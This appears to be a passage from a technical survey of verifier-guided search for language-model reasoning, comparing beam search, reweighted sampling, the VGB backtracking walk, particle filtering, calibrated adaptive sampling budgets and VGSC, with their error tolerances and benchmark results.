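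A better verifier should still make search more reliable. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) train a verifier to estimate both how likely each step is to break a valid argument and how likely it is to repair a broken one. Its score follows the two-state model of errors and repairs, so it can recover after a correction, unlike a score based on the first error. They report that beam search did 5.6% better on average with this verifier than with the Qwen verifier that Cinquin and colleagues used.

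The effect of budget is more consistent. The OVM's lead in the Game of 24 shrank to 3.0 points when the number of candidates rose from 20 to 100. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, recommends beam search for hard questions with small budgets and best-of-N for simple tasks with large ones. These results support its advice about budgets, but the advice about hard questions fits the evidence less well, because in Yu and colleagues' experiment guiding a single solution helped most on problems of medium difficulty and little on the hardest.

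Dalal and colleagues suggest that developers compare a beam of two with plain sampling on a small set of problems with known answers, and give up on wider search if the beam doesn't help. Close scores can also be a sign that the search may choose wrongly. In one subject, the top two candidates' perplexity scores differed by less than 0.1 in 44% of selections, and in one of those selections the search dropped the correct path over a difference of 0.009.

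## Search methods that depend less on the scores

If a program knew the exact value of every prefix, it could reach a right answer on every attempt, as long as the generator can solve the problem at least occasionally. At each step, it would multiply the generator's probability for each possible next step by the value after that step, then sample from the result:

new probability of a step = P(step | prefix) × V(prefix + step) / V(prefix)

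These probabilities add up to 1 because exact values meet the consistency condition that a prefix's value is the average of the values that can follow it. After "48 rolls" in the baker problem, the chance of writing "8 bags" rises from 0.80 to 0.8 × 0.95 / 0.78 ≈ 0.97, and the chance of "$144" falls from 0.20 to 0.03. Even solutions that take the $144 step end correctly, because later reweighting steers them into continuations that recover from it.

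Multiplying these probabilities over a whole solution y makes every intermediate value cancel, since each one appears once above the line and once below it:

new probability of y = P(y | problem) × (1 if y is right, 0 if wrong) / V(problem)

The search therefore produces only correct solutions, in the same proportions as among the generator's own successes. A program could get the same result by sampling whole solutions until a checker accepts one, but that takes 1,000 attempts on average when the value is 0.001.

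*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) shows that beam search can do worse than this kind of sampling even with exact values. In its example, one opening always earns a tiny reward, while another usually earns nothing but sometimes earns the full reward. The first opening's average reward is twice the second's, so beam search keeps only the first. Reweighted sampling earns the full reward at least a third of the time. The example depends on partial credit. If solutions are simply right or wrong, some next step always has at least the current value, so a search with exact values that considers every next step must end at a right answer.

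### How small errors add up

Real scores are estimates, and step-by-step reweighting can magnify their errors. Rohatgi and colleagues illustrate this with a generator that writes a, b or c with equal probability at each position. A string is correct if it contains no c, so a and b should be equally common across correct strings. Suppose the verifier's values are exact, except that they are 10% too high whenever the latest letter is a.

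The program then chooses a with probability 1.1/2.1 ≈ 52.4%. Over 400 positions, it writes about 209.5 a's on average when it should write 200, a shift of about one standard deviation, which is 10. At 10,000 positions, the shift is nearly five standard deviations, and the strings the program writes hardly overlap with those it should write. This happens because the shift grows in proportion to the length, while the standard deviation grows only with the square root of the length.

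Every string is still correct, and no single score is more than 10% too high. The error builds up because the scores break the consistency condition, so the intermediate scores no longer cancel. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the error does not build up when the scores satisfy the condition, even if they are wrong. When a network learns each score separately, nothing ensures that its scores satisfy the condition.

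A score can also come one token too late. In a second example, the verifier gives each prefix the value that the previous prefix should have had. Every candidate for the next token therefore gets the same score, so the scores can't help choose between them. The score after the following token shows whether the choice was good, which would help a program that could undo the choice.

### A random walk that can go back

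VGB, the method that Rohatgi and colleagues propose, adds one option to step-by-step reweighting, which is to delete the last token. The program moves around the tree of prefixes, starting from the problem. At each prefix it gives every possible move a weight:

- Adding a token has a weight equal to the generator's probability for that token times the score of the longer prefix.
- Deleting the last token has a weight equal to the score of the current prefix.

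It picks a move at random in proportion to these weights. (In the version they analyse, it also stays where it is half the time, a technical device that makes the walk settle down.)

Suppose the verifier scores the "$144" prefix at 0.50 when its true value is 0.10, and all its other scores are exact. If we treat each line as one token, the weights at "48 rolls" are 0.76 for "8 bags", 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.10 for "$144" and 0.78 for going back. The inflated score makes the program take the bad step 6% of the time instead of 1%. But it also makes the program retreat from that step 83% of the time instead of 50%, because the weight for going back is 0.50 and the weights for going forward total only 0.10.

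Over a long walk these two effects cancel exactly. Each pair of neighbouring prefixes has a connection, and the score of the longer prefix multiplies the weight in both directions. Measured from the start of the tree, the connection's strength is

P(longer prefix | problem) × score(longer prefix)

In the long run, the walk spends time at each prefix in proportion to the total strength of its connections. A finished solution connects only to the prefix before it, so its share of the time depends only on the generator's probability of writing it and its final score. If an answer checker supplies that score, the walk visits finished solutions in exactly the right proportions, even if the scores of unfinished prefixes are wrong. Alistair Sinclair and Mark Jerrum introduced the original form of this walk in 1989 to turn approximate counts of a problem's solutions into random samples of them.

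### What the walk guarantees and what it costs

The errors still affect how long the walk takes. Suppose every intermediate score is within a factor of 1 + ε of the true value, and the final scores are exact. For solutions of n tokens, Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the walk gets as close as desired to the right distribution after a number of moves that grows as

n² × (1 + ε)⁴

apart from logarithmic factors. Scores that are wrong by a factor of two can multiply the bound by 16, but that multiple is the same for a solution of 50 tokens as for one of 5,000.

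With exact scores, the weights for going forward add up to the weight for going back, so the program is equally likely to do either. A walk without drift needs about n² moves to cover a distance of n. The program may also stop partway through a solution and have to start again, which raises the total to about n³, although a known modification brings this back to n². If each move covers one token, a 20,000-token trace would need on the order of 400 million moves. Treating a long block of text as one move would greatly reduce that number, but each move would then take more computation.

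The assumption about errors is also strict because it concerns the ratio between a prefix's score and its true value. A score of 0.02 for a prefix whose true value is 0.0001 is off by less than 0.02, but it is 200 times too high. A score of 0 for a viable prefix violates any limit on the ratio, and the walk never enters that prefix. Ordinary training limits the average squared difference between scores and outcomes, which does not control these ratios. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that a limit on absolute errors is not enough for any efficient method, unless the limit is exponentially small.

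They also prove a weaker result that does not require exact final scores and needs only the average ratio to be moderate, in both directions, over prefixes of correct solutions. The bound on the number of moves grows as n⁵, and the result guarantees only that most correct solutions keep a reasonable share of their proper probability. A program can still find a correct answer by drawing several samples and checking them.

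### Tests of the walk

In experiments, Rohatgi and colleagues stopped the walk at the first finished solution, which is faster but can bias the results. The clearest test used a small language model trained to write balanced brackets, mostly square ones. The researchers gave this model a difficult beginning of 16 round brackets, trained a value model on 10,000 completions, and drew 3,000 samples with each method.

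| Method | Correct | Different correct completions | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator alone | 2.8% | 43 | 17 |
| Step-by-step reweighting | 58.0% | 132 | 17 |
| VGB | 93.2% | 137 | 393 |
| VGB with momentum | 96.4% | 120 | 78 |
| Best of 8 at each token | 97.5% | 18 | 136 |

Backtracking raised accuracy from 58.0% to 93.2% but took 23 times as many steps. A user with an answer checker could use the same number of steps to draw 23 independent reweighted samples and almost certainly find a correct one. Choosing the best of eight candidates at each token took less computation and was more accurate, but it kept returning the same 18 completions. VGB is therefore most useful to someone who needs varied correct solutions, for example as training data. The momentum version, which makes the walk less likely to reverse direction, avoided most of the extra steps. But in a further test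 with 12 difficult beginnings, it matched the right distribution no better than simple reweighting, while ordinary VGB was closer on all 12.

Another test reproduced the late scores of the second example. The true value at some positions depended on whether a sum was odd or even, which is hard for networks to learn, but the next position revealed the answer. VGB found correct strings faster than reweighting did, even in clock time, and its advantage was larger for longer strings.

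The walk can also help without a trained value model. Rohatgi and colleagues asked a small Qwen model for a sentence without the letter "e". The usual method blocks any token that contains an "e". In one sample, the model had begun a word it could then no longer spell, so it wrote "hamburgars". VGB could delete the beginning of such a word, and another language model more often picked VGB's sentences as the more coherent ones.

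None of these tests used more than about 50 tokens or involved a mathematical argument. Later work has extended the method to other kinds of generator. *VGB for Masked Diffusion Model* (2026) applies it to models that fill in masked tokens in any order, and lets the walk mask tokens again. *Imperfect Verifiers, Exact Targets* (2026) adapts it to continuous data, where larger errors in the scores slowed the walk but did not change its final accuracy.

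### Many partial solutions at once

A walk that makes one move at a time cannot use parallel hardware well. *Particle filtering* avoids this by keeping N partial solutions, called particles. The program extends each by one step, then draws N survivors at random with replacement, favouring those whose scores rose most. A strong particle may survive as several copies, and a weak one may disappear.

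Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, prove that the result differs from the right distribution by at most

√(n² × C × (D + 1) / N)

Here n is the number of steps, C is the largest factor by which one step can raise the value, and D measures the error in the scores. The run takes only n rounds, because the particles advance together. But with 100 steps, C = 2 and perfect scores, the formula requires 2 million particles to guarantee a difference below 0.1. Golowich and colleagues also prove that any method that never looks ahead needs more particles as solutions get longer, even when every score is within a constant factor of the true value.

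In practice, far fewer particles can be enough for a single answer. On 500 MATH problems, with a small Qwen2.5 generator and the Qwen team's 7-billion-parameter step verifier, 32 particles did at least as well as best-of-32 on the vast majority of problems. But better value estimates did not make the method more accurate. When Golowich and colleagues exaggerated the differences between scores, the estimated distribution moved further from the right one, yet accuracy often rose. They suspect that sharper scores remove more wrong solutions but also lose some kinds of right ones. That would suit someone who needs only one right answer, and the result shows that sampling faithfully and answering accurately are different goals.

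### When the size of a score matters

A program that only ranks prefixes can use scores that aren't true probabilities, because only their order matters. The values themselves must be accurate if the program uses them to decide how many solutions to sample.

If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the number of attempts needed for a probability C of at least one success is

N = log(1 − C) / log(1 − p)

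For a 99% chance of at least one success (C = 0.99), the program needs 7 attempts if each has a probability p = 0.5 of succeeding, and 44 if p = 0.1. If a verifier gives p as 0.9 when it is actually 0.1, the program makes only two attempts and has a 19% chance of at least one success.

In *Know What You Don't Know*, Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) compared scores from the same Qwen step verifier with success rates from rollouts by six generators. The scores were usually too high, especially for weak generators and hard problems. On two years of AIME competition problems, the score and the success rate differed by an average of 0.51 for a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model in DeepSeek's R1 family. A step verifier's scores can be expected to differ from success rates, and the verifier also has no information about which model will continue the chain.

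To correct the scores, Park and colleagues took 500 questions from the MATH training set, sampled rollouts from each prefix of the generator's solutions, and recorded the share that succeeded. They then replaced the verifier's output layer with one that predicts several quantiles of the success rate. For a quantile β, a prediction r and a measured rate p, the loss is

β × max(0, p − r) + (1 − β) × max(0, r − p)

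With β = 0.1, the loss penalizes guessing too high nine times as much as guessing too low by the same amount. The best prediction is therefore low enough that the true rate should fall below it only about one time in ten. A single average would be too high for many questions, and those would get too few samples.

The correction reduced the gap on AIME from 0.51 to 0.07 for the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. Much of that improvement may come from learning that the generator rarely succeeds on these problems, rather than from telling them apart. The program still gave AIME problems 91% to 100% of the maximum budget on average.

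Park and colleagues then let the program choose its own budget for best-of-N, up to 64 solutions. It used the corrected scores to set the budget and the original ones to pick the winner. On 500 MATH problems, the results for three generators were:

| Generator | One solution | Always 64 | Adaptive, original scores | Adaptive, corrected scores | Share of the 64 used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 22.6% | 47.6% | 22.8% | 46.2% | 64% |
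| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 79.9% | 85.4% | 79.9% | 83.7% | 23% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 75.6% | 86.4% | 75.7% | 85.7% | 31% |

With the original scores, the program sampled barely more than one solution per problem with every generator. It had to set the budget before the generator wrote anything, when a step verifier has no mistakes to find. The corrected scores saved 36% to 77% of the samples across the six generators and lowered accuracy by 0.7 to 2.2 points.

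On AIME, the program saved less than 10% of the samples. R1-Qwen-7B's accuracy fell from 26.7% to 18.0%, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B's rose from 11.7% to 18.9%. Much of these changes is probably chance, because there were only 60 problems and the program used nearly the full sample budget.

Adaptive budgets did better in beam search with the two reasoning models. When the corrected scores set the number of candidates per prefix, R1-Qwen-7B's accuracy rose from 82.8% to 87.4% on MATH and from 13.3% to 31.7% on AIME, with less than half the usual generation. Sampling fewer candidates may have helped directly by giving the verifier fewer chances to overrate one. *Distributional Process Reward Models* (2026) tests a different correction on the same two problem sets and also finds that accuracy rises steadily with the budget once the scores are corrected. Good calibration can show that a problem is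 out of a model's reach, but more samples won't then solve it, and accuracy on AIME stayed near zero at every budget for the paper's 1-billion-parameter Llama model.

### Combining correctness, value and a vote

Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, use both kinds of score while a solution is being written. Their method, VGSC, takes one proposed step at a time from the generator and accepts it with probability

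(S × V̂)^α

S is a step verifier's estimate that the step is correct, V̂ is a value model's estimate that the solution will succeed, and α sets how strongly the scores count. If the program rejects five proposals in a row, it picks one of them at random, favouring those with higher scores. It writes five solutions independently this way and takes a majority vote.

Suppose one step restates the problem and scores S = 0.95 and V̂ = 0.40, while another makes progress and scores 0.90 and 0.80. Their acceptance probabilities are 0.38 and 0.72 at α = 1. At α = 10, both are below 4%, so the program usually rejects all five proposals and then has to pick one of them, and the second step is about 600 times as likely to be picked as the first. With a large α, the method therefore comes close to picking the best of five proposals. It still differs from beam search because the five solutions are never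 ranked against each other, so one overrated beginning cannot replace the other four.

The product comes from a formula for sampling solutions that the step verifier rates highly. The formula's second factor covers only the remaining steps. Fadeeva and colleagues replace it with a value model that reads the whole prefix, so a wrong step can lower both factors. The method is therefore a reasonable approximation of the original formula.

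They tested it on five sets of problems in mathematics, science, common sense and logic. The generator was Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and the step verifier was again the Qwen team's 7-billion-parameter model. They trained the value model from that verifier, using ten rollouts per prefix.

| Method | Average accuracy | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|
| One solution | 47.9% | 587 |
| Majority vote of 25 | 56.2% | 14,778 |
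| Vote of 25, weighted by step verifier | 59.4% | 14,791 |
| Beam search by step correctness | 46.0% | 19,837 |
| Beam search by value | 58.7% | 12,337 |
| Beam search by value, then a vote | 60.7% | 12,639 |
| VGSC, α = 1 | 59.5% | 10,138 |
| VGSC, α = 10 | 63.1% | 15,179 |

Beam search guided by step correctness did worse than a single unguided solution, while the same search guided by value gained more than ten points. The likely cause is that the step verifier gives higher scores to steps that are correct but don't advance the solution. Fadeeva and colleagues give an example of this, and the high token count also fits the explanation.

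VGSC beat the strongest alternative by 2.4 points, but that figure uses whichever of four settings of α did best on the test problems. On MATH, which supplied the verifiers' training problems, its lead over the weighted vote was less than a point. Using both scores helped only slightly. At α = 10, the value model alone reached 62.4% and the step verifier alone 61.8%, so much of the benefit must come from how the method uses the scores. Running the large verifiers also adds a lot of computation. By the paper's estimate, VGSC at α = 10 needed over six times as much as a plain majority vote of 25.

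When Fadeeva and colleagues added noise to the scores, VGSC's accuracy stayed comparatively stable, especially on science questions, where beam search lost more accuracy. Larger budgets reduced beam search's accuracy on science and olympiad problems, while VGSC remained among the best methods at almost every budget. These tests used 100 problems from each set.

### What each method needs from its scores

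The methods tolerate different kinds of error:

| Method | What the intermediate scores must get right | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search | the order of the best candidates | short solutions and long traces |
| Step-by-step reweighting | ratios between scores, more exactly as solutions get longer | up to about 50 tokens |
| VGB | rough agreement with the true value, within a constant factor | up to about 50 tokens |
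| Particle filtering | rough agreement on average | MATH and AIME, with a small non-reasoning model |
| VGSC | relative size, with some tolerance for noise | solutions averaging 3 to 10 steps |
| Adaptive budgets | the actual probability of success | MATH and AIME, including reasoning models |

A verifier can meet one of these requirements and fail another. If it doubles every intermediate score, beam search is unchanged and VGB is at worst slower, but an adaptive budget becomes far too small. If it swaps the scores of two close candidates, beam search can drop the better one, though the budget hardly changes. Maximin search, which favours a varied set of prefixes, is also less sensitive to such swaps than a strict ranking is.

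A search needs no scores if a program can prove that a choice cannot lead to a solution. In *CORE* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a checker that rejects a partial solution returns a set of earlier choices that no valid solution can contain together. The search goes back to the latest of these choices and never tries that combination again. In the Game of 24 with 4, 9, 10 and 13, such a checker could rule out the step 4 + 9 = 13, and the search would go straight back to the first move. With Qwen2.5-7B, CORE solved 92.0% of 200 Game of 24 puzzles, compared with 88.0% for Tree of Thoughts, an earlier search method. The guarantee that the search discards no valid solution holds only if the checker never rules out a valid choice, which excludes learned verifiers and most informal mathematics.

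Of the newer methods, only adaptive budgets have been tried on models that write long reasoning traces, and that evidence is limited. In Park and colleagues' tests on AIME, best-of-64 with R1-Qwen-7B scored only about half as well as Wang and colleagues' plain majority vote with a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on a similar set of competitions, so the tests may have cut many traces short. Wang and colleagues' value-guided search, which makes few selections and ends with a weighted vote, is still the better-tested option for long traces.
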